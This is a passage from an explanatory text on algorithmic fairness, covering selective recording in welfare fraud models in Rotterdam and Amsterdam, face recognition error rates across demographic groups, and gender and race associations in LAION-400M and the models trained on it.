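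Adding the neighbourhood to the model would improve its predictions of arrests, because the first defendant is more likely to be caught again. But if neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, the second defendant is more likely to reoffend, so the model would rank the two in the wrong order. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of models, leaving out an attribute improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike in the other inputs, the attribute is correlated with the recorded and true outcomes in opposite directions.

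One study used 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county to test whether leaving out a variable could improve predictions. The variables were age, prior arrests and whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody had recorded the actual offences, so the researchers had to simulate them. Leaving out the district improved predictions under some assumptions about crime and made them worse under others, and the arrest data were not enough to determine which assumptions were right.

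To test for counterfactual fairness, an analyst would have to estimate what arrest record a defendant of another race would have for the same conduct. In a 2020 essay that appears in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus cite the number of previous offences as an attribute that can reflect biased policing. But to adjust that number, the analyst needs to know how likely the police are to arrest people of each race for the same conduct.

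Researchers have estimated this for a few offences. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study in Seattle that used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs, then compared the results with arrests. Among people who delivered drugs, the police arrested Black people at a higher rate than white people, partly because of where they concentrated their officers.

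## Welfare fraud checks in Rotterdam and Amsterdam: selective records and an attempt to correct them

Records of welfare fraud depend on whom a city investigates, just as arrest records depend on where the police look for crime. A city learns whether a claim was wrongful only by checking it, so its data leave out everyone it did not investigate. Rotterdam and Amsterdam both trained models on such selective records to decide whom to investigate next. Amsterdam also tried to remove the discrimination it found in its model, but the model discriminated again when the city used it on new applicants.

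### How past suspicion shapes the records

Suppose 20% of claims are wrongful in each of two groups of 1,000 welfare recipients. The city checks 100 people from the comparison group at random. It also checks 100 people from the protected group, but only after a convincing tip.

| Group | Wrongful claims | People checked | Wrongful claims found | Rate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 200 of 1,000 | 100, at random | 20 | 20% |
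| Protected | 200 of 1,000 | 100, after tips | 60 | 60% |

A model trained on these 200 records learns to rate members of the protected group as three times as likely to have a wrongful claim. This can happen even if every label is correct and no investigator is prejudiced. Testing the model on more records of the same kind would not expose the error, because those records would contain the same gap.

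Using the model then creates a feedback loop, because its predictions determine what data the city collects next. Suppose the model knows only which group people belong to, so the city spends all of the next year's 200 checks on the protected group. It finds 40 wrongful claims, and the group's recorded rate falls to 100 out of 300, or 33%. That is still above the comparison group's 20%, so the protected group gets all the checks the following year too. After ten years its recorded rate is 22%, close to the true rate, but its members have had 2,000 extra checks while the comparison group has had none.

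Selective recording can also make a group look less likely to commit fraud than it is. If officials investigate members of one group on weak grounds, most of those checks find nothing, and the group's fraud rate among people checked is low. But if the city records everyone it never investigated as honest, the group with the most investigations tends to look worst. Evidence that officials treated a group unfairly therefore doesn't show whether a model trained on their records will overestimate or underestimate that group's risk.

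### Rotterdam's fraud scores

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model that the consulting firm Accenture had helped to build. Each year it investigated about 1,000 of the people with the highest scores. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, while officials visited others at home and counted their toothbrushes. Hundreds of people lost their benefits, according to *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Its journalists obtained the model, its code and, through a mistake by the city, its training data without the labels. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain how they analyzed the model in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*.

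The training data came from 12,707 past investigations, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, and each person had the label "fraud" or "no fraud". The investigations included random checks, follow-ups to anonymous tips, and themed investigations, for example of all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The city also added cases that the model had selected and retrained the model every year, which creates a feedback loop. About half of the people in the training data had the fraud label, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients.

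Braun and colleagues point out that such a mixture can create a false pattern. If tips uncover more fraud than themed investigations do, and more women than men enter the data through tips, the model will associate women with fraud. They could not establish which groups this affected, but they found that the data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Age was nevertheless the model's most important input, and younger people got higher scores.

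The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, marital status and neighbourhood. About 20 concerned language, including one that represented 265 languages with number codes. Many recipients had the code 0, which the city could not explain. These recipients were over-represented among people with high scores. Other inputs came from caseworkers' subjective notes, including comments on people's appearance. In fields such as "attitude", caseworkers wrote fewer comments about people who spoke little Dutch. For one invented profile of a migrant worker, the missing comments slightly raised the score.

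### Group and individual tests of the Rotterdam model

Braun and colleagues compared real groups in the data, then ran attribute-flip tests on the same records. They counted the top 10% of scores as high risk, and parents were 1.7 times as common in that group as in the data overall. The flip test scored the same people as childless and as parents of one child, and the factor for parents fell to 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other attributes that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship.

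Comparing women's and men's average scores understates how much the model penalised women for their sex. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only the sex from male to female in the flip test raised a score by almost 0.02. The average gap was smaller because women's other attributes partly offset the penalty.

Language had a stronger effect. When the journalists changed everyone's Dutch to poor, the model rated 2.2 times as many people high risk as when they changed it to good. Money problems also more than doubled the chance of a high-risk score in the group comparison. When the journalists combined several characteristics, the profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be rated high risk as that of a single Dutch man.

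Braun and colleagues could not check whether the groups with high scores had more wrongful claims, because they did not have the labels. They would also have needed to know which people the city had picked at random. In its own evaluation, the city found the model only 50% better than random selection at predicting fraud. If that means 50% more successful checks, about 32% of the people the model selected had broken a rule, compared with 21% of people picked at random.

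According to the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, a Rotterdam alderman had said there was "no bias in both the input and output". In 2021 the city's audit office published a critical report. In questions to the government, members of the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, cited the concern that the model could pick up ethnic background indirectly, for example through low literacy. In its reply (Tweede Kamer, 2021), the government reported the city's answer that the model estimates the risk of fraud and does not detect fraud itself. That is accurate, but a high estimate was enough to start an investigation.

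Rotterdam suspended the model in mid-2021, after changing the inputs four times without eliminating the bias. The city later accepted that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background. The model's code contained a test for groups over-represented among high scores, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

### Amsterdam's first model

Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019. That year the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. Amsterdam wanted Smart Check to screen new welfare applications fairly, reduce the number of investigations and increase the share that found a problem. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes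 how the city consulted outside experts, tested for bias and disclosed the model to journalists.

Amsterdam trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The label recorded whether an application had been "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. The model's 15 inputs included an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses, but not sex, nationality, age or postcode. It would therefore have passed any attribute-flip test for those four, because changing them could not change its output.

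To look for proxies, the city compared the model's errors across groups. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the system, lists age, country of birth and nationality among the sensitive characteristics that it examined. The city did not check whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* added parents to the analysis and published these figures for the first model:

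| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, among those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

If avoiding a flag is the favourable outcome, the discrimination score for non-Dutch applicants is 0.47 − 0.65 = −0.18. However, the false discovery rate, the share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged, was higher for Dutch applicants. As with the risk scores in Broward County, these measures generally can't all be equal across groups when the groups' base rates differ.

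The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that needless investigations would burden each group equally. This measure can still leave applicants who had done nothing wrong more likely to be flagged in one group than in the other. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these records warranted investigation, so a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch applicants could be flagged wrongly. If the false positive share had been 13.7% for both groups, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong and 26% of the Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong.

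The first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions and found that they, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Selective recording may explain the difference. If caseworkers sent women and Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds, investigators would have found problems in a smaller share of those cases, and a model trained on the results would rate both groups as lower risk.

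### Reweighting the records

To correct the nationality gap, Amsterdam gave some training records more influence than others and left their labels unchanged. The standard formula for this is:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has it. In an invented set of 1,000 investigations, 600 involved people with a Western nationality and 400 involved people with a non-Western one. Investigators found a problem in 240 cases in each group, which is 40% of the Western group and 60% of the non-Western group.

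| Nationality | Label | Records | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | Investigation-worthy | 240 | 0.6 × 0.48 / 0.24 = 1.20 | 288 |
| Western | Not worthy | 360 | 0.6 × 0.52 / 0.36 = 0.87 | 312 |
| Non-Western | Investigation-worthy | 240 | 0.4 × 0.48 / 0.24 = 0.80 | 192 |
| Non-Western | Not worthy | 160 | 0.4 × 0.52 / 0.16 = 1.30 | 208 |

After weighting, 48% of each group has the label "investigation-worthy". During training, a mistake about a non-Western applicant who did nothing wrong counts 1.3 times as much as before, so treating proxies for nationality as signs of risk reduces the model's training error less.

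According to Lighthouse Reports, Amsterdam raised and lowered the weights for the same four combinations as in this table. The city may therefore have used the standard formula, but other methods could change the weights in the same directions.

Reweighting assumes that the gap in the labels is a distortion. If the groups really differ, the model learns something false. Reweighting also balances the labels, while the city wanted to balance wrongful flags. A model can still make unequal errors on balanced data, as happened with the relabelled census records. However, the model never receives nationality, so reweighting, unlike separate thresholds, doesn't lead it to treat people with identical files differently because of their nationality.

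On the earlier applications, the correction worked as the city had hoped. The false positive share became almost the same for Western and non-Western nationals, and in internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the model was still more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did an existing gap that disadvantaged full-time parents.

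### The live pilot

The city then used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while the Dutch Algorithm Register gives April to July. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| Who screened the applications | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, earlier applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
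| Reweighted model, earlier applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The pilot also did not make investigations more efficient. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. In November 2023 the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project, which had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot with such bias. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate.

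### Why parity on old data need not last

A model can have equal error rates across groups in one dataset but not in another, because the mix of people within each group differs. Suppose a model wrongly flags 50% of applicants with several past addresses and 10% of everyone else. In the old data, a quarter of Dutch applicants and a quarter of non-Dutch applicants have several addresses, so the model wrongly flags 20% of each group (0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10%). Among new applicants, 40% of the Dutch and 15% of the non-Dutch have several addresses, so it now wrongly flags 26% of Dutch applicants and 16% of non-Dutch applicants.

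Selective recording makes such changes more likely, because the training data describe people whom officials chose to investigate, while the model screens everyone who applies. More than half of Amsterdam's training records were labelled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A model that flags 80% of the applications that warrant investigation and 20% of those that don't would make 400 correct flags and 100 wrong ones among 1,000 records split evenly between the two. Among 1,000 new applications of which 70 warrant investigation, it would make 56 correct flags and 186 wrong ones.

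Lighthouse Reports therefore suggests that the threshold for a flag, a score of 0.56, was too low for the pilot. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have contributed. If the pilot had included 800 women and 800 men, with false positive shares of 11% and 9%, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time. For shares of 22% and 18%, which have the same ratio, the probability would be about 5%. The city also failed to reproduce all of its own earlier results when it reran the analysis for the journalists, so small differences between stages may not be reliable.

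### Was the model worse than the caseworkers?

Before the pilot, the city stated in its register that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The results after reweighting reassured De Koning, and when the pilot went badly, he wanted about another year to improve the model. Deloitte and two data protection bodies had approved the project.

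The Participation Council, whose 15 members include welfare recipients and their advocates, had opposed the experiment. The city followed its advice to use fewer inputs and drop age, but in March 2022 the council called for the experiment to end, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned before the pilot that equal results by nationality would not protect smaller groups, such as women with a migrant background. He also doubted that a government should use past behaviour to judge what citizens will do, and asked why the city did not instead look for people missing out on benefits.

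Stopping the pilot returned the decisions to caseworkers, whom the city had also found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council answered that her council had always said the existing process discriminated too.

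Chen's comparison is fair, but it supports using a model only if the model is less biased or finds more wrongful claims. Smart Check did neither convincingly in the pilot. Harry Bodaar, a welfare adviser to the city, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate applicants again. The city has promised a report on its caseworkers' bias but has postponed it several times.

### Similar systems elsewhere

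By 2026, other European agencies had also withdrawn systems of this kind. The Dutch education agency used a simple set of rules from 2012 to 2023 to select students for checks, and *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that these rules contributed to indirect discrimination. According to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026), Sweden suspended a model for benefit checks in November 2025 after investigations found that it wrongly flagged marginalised groups too often. The Swedish data protection authority (IMY) had opened an inquiry that June and later closed the case, according to its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*.

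France's family benefits agency, CNAF, which pays 13.8 million households, replaced its model. It used the old one to select 166,000 checks in 2024. Campaigners are challenging the agency before France's highest administrative court. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) cites a 2025 internal study that acknowledged the algorithm's discriminatory effects.

The new model, in use since January 2026, avoids selective recording. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains that the agency trained it on 12,000 randomly selected files and excluded sex, nationality, address and the results of earlier checks. CNAF will leave the model unchanged for several years so that the checks it triggers can't influence its later predictions. But a fixed model can become outdated as claimants and rules change. The previous model used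 data from 2015 to 2017 and stayed in use until the new one replaced it.

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that no such redesign is enough, because reliable data on who commits fraud do not exist and removing proxies leaves deeper inequalities in the data. Amnesty wants governments to ban risk profiling in welfare, policing and migration. Its argument about unreliable data is stronger for fraud, which requires intent, than for overpayments, which random checks can measure. The French model predicts overpayments of at least €600 lasting six months or more, which affected 18% of the randomly checked files. Only 7% of the checks triggered by the old model ended in a finding of fraud.

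A model trained on randomly selected records can still give groups different scores. The French model gives higher scores to households that receive the minimum-income benefit and lower scores to those earning more than one and a half times the minimum wage. If poorer households receive more overpayments because their benefits have more complicated rules, the higher scores are accurate, but these households still face more investigations. An analyst who accepts the risk of error as an explanatory attribute would not count this as group discrimination, but Amnesty International would, because it holds that unequal base rates often result from earlier discrimination.

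## Photographs from the web: missing groups and learned associations

Like Rotterdam's fraud records, collections of photographs from the web contain too few people from some groups, and a model trained on them tends to make more mistakes about people from those groups. The collections also show people of one sex or race more often in certain settings or beside certain words, and models learn these associations. Adding pictures may not fix this, because a dataset could contain equal numbers of women and men and still show most of the women in kitchens.

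### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru made the first fault widely known with *Gender Shades* (2018). They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph of their face. In two sets of test photographs then in use, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so good results on them were little evidence of accuracy for people with darker skin. They collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by skin type. The table gives the share of people whose sex each program got wrong.

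| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The companies had not published their training data, so the study could measure the gap but not prove what caused it. In a 2019 follow-up, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that newer versions of the three programs had error rates 18 to 30 percentage points lower for darker-skinned women. The companies could largely fix the problem within about a year, whatever its cause.

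### How face recognition goes wrong

In face recognition, a different task, a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called a template, and the program compares the two templates to get a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the program reports a match. It can miss a true match or report a false match between two different people. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more misses.

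Police and shops mostly use the technology for searches, in which the program compares one photograph with every photograph in a database. The false positive rate of a search is the share of people not in the database for whom the program nevertheless returns somebody. Small differences in the false match rate grow in a search, because every comparison is another chance of a mistake:

P(at least one false match) = 1 − (1 − false match rate)ᴺ

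The chance of at least one false match in a database search is 1 − (1 − F)^N, where F is the false match rate for a single comparison and N is the number of photographs of other people in the database. In *Face Recognition*, a talk about tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) reports one algorithm's false match rates for men aged 20 to 35. At a single threshold, they ranged from 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550, depending on where the men were born. If the database held 1,000 photographs of other men from the same region as the man in the search photograph, the formula gives a 4% chance of a false match at the lower rate and 48% at the higher one. The formula does not fit all algorithms, because some search in other ways.

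### British police tests

In the UK, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates the Cognitec algorithm that searches the Police National Database, which police forces use to share intelligence. The Home Office published its *Summary* (2025) of the results that December. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them from agencies for actors and extras, and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs. This database had roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men, so its composition cannot explain the differences in this table.

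| Group | False positive rate at a threshold of 0.8 | True matches missed at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 17.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 9.5% |

At the lower threshold, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The figure for all Black people hides a large difference between women and men, just as the lender's approval rates do when an analyst looks at race and sex separately. At the higher threshold, there were no false positives in any group, but the algorithm missed 13% of true matches for Black people, 9% for white people and 2% for Asian people.

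Which gap matters more depends on the use. In a police search, a miss may spare a guilty person, while a false positive can make a suspect of an innocent person in the database who looks like the one in the search photograph. The laboratory estimated which groups these innocent people would come from if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. The estimate uses a lenient threshold of 0.7, at which about 13% of searches for people not in the database would return a match.

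| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top matches |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

The laboratory points out that whom police search for can affect these shares more than the algorithm does. If police searched equally often for all six groups, Black women would make up 37% of the wrong matches instead of 9%. The algorithm still has a large effect, since Black women account for 1% of the searches in the table but 9% of the wrong matches. The shares would also differ with the real police database, which is unlikely to contain equal numbers of each group.

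A second algorithm did much better on the same photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers the program that the Home Office plans to use in its new matching service. Over a wide range of thresholds, the program found every true match and returned no false ones, so there was no gap between groups. At a much stricter threshold, it missed 7.5% of true matches for Black people and 2.6% for Asian people. The photographs were mostly clear and well posed. Images from security cameras are often worse and might expose differences that this test could not.

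### When a test is too small to find a gap

Live face recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with those on a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of the same group of volunteers walking repeatedly through London crowds. The table shows how often the program wrongly matched them with someone on a watchlist of 180,000.

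| Threshold | Asian | Black | White | Black women | Is the difference statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.27% | 6.98% | 0.30% | 10.24% | Yes |
| 50 | 0.20% | 1.71% | 0.00% | 2.67% | Yes |
| 55 | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.00% | 0.83% | No |

Some police deployments have used a threshold of 55, and the laboratory considers the program equitable at that setting, but the evidence is thin. Only three volunteers had a false alert at 55, an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman, and the laboratory says this is too few to reveal a difference. The groups' false-alert rates fall in the same order as at the lower thresholds, so a larger test might find a significant gap at 55 as well, though the rates would be low for everyone.

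The laboratory also counts a significant gap as acceptable if its consequences are negligible. With a watchlist of 1,800, false alerts should be about a hundred times rarer, so at a threshold of 50 the rate for Black women would fall to about 1 in 3,700. British police guidance suggests a limit of 1 in 1,000, so the program passes. The ratio between the groups has not changed, so a test of group discrimination that compares rates would still show the gap. The laboratory instead checks whether the rate for the worst-off group is low enough.

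### What causes the false matches

The American results are more varied, because NIST tests algorithms from many companies. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, includes an example in which the false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for East European women. The database contained about 94,000 East Asian women and 28,000 East European women, which gave the algorithm more chances to confuse East Asian women with each other, but only 3.4 times as many. West African women had a rate about 19 times that of East European women, although the database contained fewer than 11,000 of them. The algorithm must therefore have been worse at telling these women apart. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the gaps have not gone away since.

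NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that misses and false matches have different causes. Misses depend heavily on the photography. If a camera underexposes dark skin or isn't adjusted for a very tall person, the picture looks less like that person's other pictures. Better lighting and cameras can reduce the gap in miss rates between groups without any change to the algorithm.

False match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent. NIST attributes this primarily to anatomical similarity between faces, and says that a group's similarity scores can also be too high because the training data contained too few of its members. A network trained on few West African faces learns little about the features that distinguish one West African person from another, so it gives different people similar templates. This adds to the variance that any model has for a group with few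 records.

The two explanations overlap, because a network's measure of how similar two faces are depends on the features it has learned to use. Anatomy alone can't explain why two algorithms gave such different results on the same British volunteers. In a 2019 report, NIST found that some algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, while most other algorithms had high ones. Training data would explain this pattern, but the evidence is indirect because NIST tests finished products without seeing the data used to train them. A direct test would train the same network several times with different numbers of faces from one group.

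### What LAION-400M contains

The training data for some models that work with both pictures and text are public. One such dataset, LAION-400M, contains 400 million pictures from the web with their alt-text captions, the short descriptions that websites attach to images. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, 2025) labelled the people in all the pictures they could still obtain, about nine-tenths of the collection.

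Girrbach and colleagues first used a detection program to draw a box around each person, and discarded boxes too small to judge. This left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million pictures. Three existing AI models then labelled a sample of the boxes by apparent sex. The researchers used 100,000 of these boxes, mostly ones on which all three models agreed, to train a classifier that labelled the rest. They trained a second classifier for seven categories of apparent race or ethnicity in a similar way.

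About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. The rest are unclear or contain people of both sexes. White people appear in about 28% of boxes, roughly four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. In more than half of the boxes, race is unclear. Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian people each appear in a small fraction, so this dataset has the first fault as well as the second.

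To measure associations with crime, Girrbach and colleagues took 63 crime-related words and found every picture with one of them in its caption. They then compared each group's share of those pictures with its share of the whole dataset:

relative change = (share of pictures with crime words / share of all pictures) − 1

The share of pictures showing people whom the classifier labelled Middle Eastern was 206% higher among pictures with crime words than among all pictures. A group that appeared in 2% of all pictures would show the same relative change if it appeared in 6.12% of those with crime words (6.12 / 2 − 1 = 2.06).

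| Group | Relative change with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

A model that learns which words go with which pictures can link a crime word in a caption to the appearance of the person pictured, even if that person is a victim, a police officer or an actor in a crime drama. Girrbach and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which a model of this kind sometimes assigned pictures of men to crime-related categories.

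The captions also differed in tone. Among captions that were not neutral, 33% of those for pictures of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. Middle Eastern people had the highest share of any racial group, at 40%. In a separate analysis of AI-written descriptions of each person, weapons and the military were among the topics most typical of Middle Eastern men. For white people, the typical topics included ageing, pregnancy and flowers, which have little to do with any region or culture. Girrbach and colleagues interpret this as evidence that white people are the default in the dataset.

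### How reliable the labels are

The labels record how people look to a classifier, not how they identify themselves. Two human annotators checked 648 of the pictures. They never disagreed with the classifier about whether a person was a woman or a man, though they sometimes thought a picture too unclear to tell. They often disagreed about race, both with the classifier and with each other. The usual measure of such agreement is Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance:

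κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people sorted pictures into seven equally common categories, they would agree on about 14% by guessing, so agreeing on 70% would give a κ of (0.70 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14) = 0.65. The two annotators had a κ of 0.65 with each other and an average of 0.64 with the classifier, so the classifier agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Both figures show only moderate agreement. Annotators often disagreed over who was white, Latino or Middle Eastern.

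This uncertainty affects the crime figures for race more than those for sex. Girrbach and colleagues trained the classifier for race on pictures they found by searching captions for countries and related terms. It may have learned to rely partly on clothing or surroundings, as the classifier for sex sometimes did. If it were more likely to label a man Middle Eastern because he stood in a war zone, it would exaggerate the link between Middle Eastern people and violent words. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

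### From captions to models

Girrbach and colleagues next asked how closely the associations in a model follow those in its data. They took two lists of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", and kept the words that appeared often enough in the captions, which left 2,261 from one list and 356 from the other. For each word, they collected the pictures that had the word in their captions and showed only women or only men. They defined the word's dataset bias as the share of these pictures that show women.

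They measured the bias of two kinds of model. CLIP, which judges how well a text fits a picture, turns both into lists of numbers and calculates their similarity. Its bias for a word c is:

d(c) = (average similarity of c to pictures of women − average similarity of c to pictures of men) / standard deviation of all these similarities

If the average similarity is 0.26 for women and 0.22 for men, with a standard deviation of 0.05, then d(c) is 0.8 and the model associates the word with women. A negative value would mean an association with men.

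Stable Diffusion generates pictures from text. Girrbach and colleagues prompted it with "a picture of a" followed by a word such as "sailor" or "homeowner". For each word, they aimed to collect 100 pictures that showed one person whose sex was clear. They measured the model's bias as the share of those pictures that showed women.

They then drew the straight line that best predicts the model's bias from the dataset's bias across all the words, and calculated:

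R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors / sum of squared differences from the average)

R² is 1 if the line predicts every word perfectly and 0 if it does no better than predicting the average for every word. For CLIP and the longer list of words, R² was 0.71 when the pictures of women and men came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other sets of pictures. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only 0.01 to 0.03. How often a word appears with women or men in the training data is therefore a fairly good predictor of whether a model will associate that word with women.

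This is strong evidence that data and model are connected. It also covers far more words than earlier studies, which often had to compare models with employment statistics because nobody had labelled the training data. Some of the remaining variation is probably noise, since with 100 generated pictures per word, chance can easily move the share of women by 5 percentage points. Indirect links may also contribute. If "nurse" often appears with women and "ward" with "nurse", a model may associate "ward" with women even if few captions connect them directly.

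### What a good fit leaves open

Girrbach and colleagues compared words within existing models, without retraining any on changed data, so their result doesn't show how much a model's bias would fall if someone balanced the pictures for a given word. The Stable Diffusion models learned from parts of a larger collection, LAION-5B, so the comparison also assumes that the associations in LAION-5B resemble those in LAION-400M.

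The fit was weaker for the shorter list of words, probably because it contains more general terms, such as adjectives, that often describe things other than people. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions combined the words with pictures of people who were not white, which made it harder to find out what the models had learned about these groups.

The "60% to 70%" figure measures how well the line predicts differences between words, not how much of a model's bias comes from its data. We also can't tell from it whether the model's bias is larger or smaller than the dataset's, as three invented models show.

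| Share of women in pictures of | Training data | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 30% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Teachers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Nurses | 70% | 90% | 60% | 50% |

R² is 1 for all three models, even though Model A exaggerates the differences between occupations, Model B reduces them, and Model C keeps them but shows 20 percentage points fewer women in every occupation. An analyst needs the slope and position of the line to tell the models apart. For CLIP, the slope and position are not enough either, because d(c) and the share of women are in different units.

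### Bias amplification

Model A is an example of bias amplification, in which a model links a group to an outcome more strongly than its training data does. This can happen simply because a model is trained to be right as often as possible. Suppose that 70 of 100 pictures of cooking show women and 30 show men, and that the person's sex is visible in half of the pictures of women and half of the pictures of men. The model correctly labels 35 women and 15 men. In the other 50 pictures, the only clue is the kitchen, so the model's best guess is "woman" every time, and it labels 85 of the 100 pictures as women.

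| | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the data | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| In the predictions | 35 + 50 = 85 | 15 | 85% |

The model amplifies the link by 15 percentage points and makes 15 mistakes, all on pictures of men. Guessing "woman" at random for 70% of the unclear pictures would preserve the original proportions but produce about 21 mistakes. Ordinary training therefore favors the guess that amplifies the link, because it produces fewer mistakes. The employer's model amplified a pattern in the same way when it turned a lower chance of an interview into a certain refusal.

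*Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), by Jieyu Zhao, Tianlu Wang and colleagues, found this in real pictures. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking pictures in the training data, but the trained model labelled only 16% of the cooks as men. The researchers then limited how far the predictions as a whole could depart from the proportions in the training data, which reduced amplification by 40% to 48% with almost no loss of accuracy.

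*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, a 2019 study by some of the same researchers, found that models still amplified the link with sex even when each labelled object or activity appeared equally often with women and men. One reason is that pictures contain many things nobody has labelled. If pictures of women cooking include children more often than pictures of men cooking, for instance, a model can use the children as a proxy for sex.

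*Directional Bias Amplification* (2021), by Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky, separates two errors that the 2017 measure of amplification combined. A model may wrongly label a cook as a woman because the photograph shows a kitchen, or wrongly label a person as cooking because the person is a woman. A developer could prevent the first error by not having the model predict sex at all, but this would not prevent the second.

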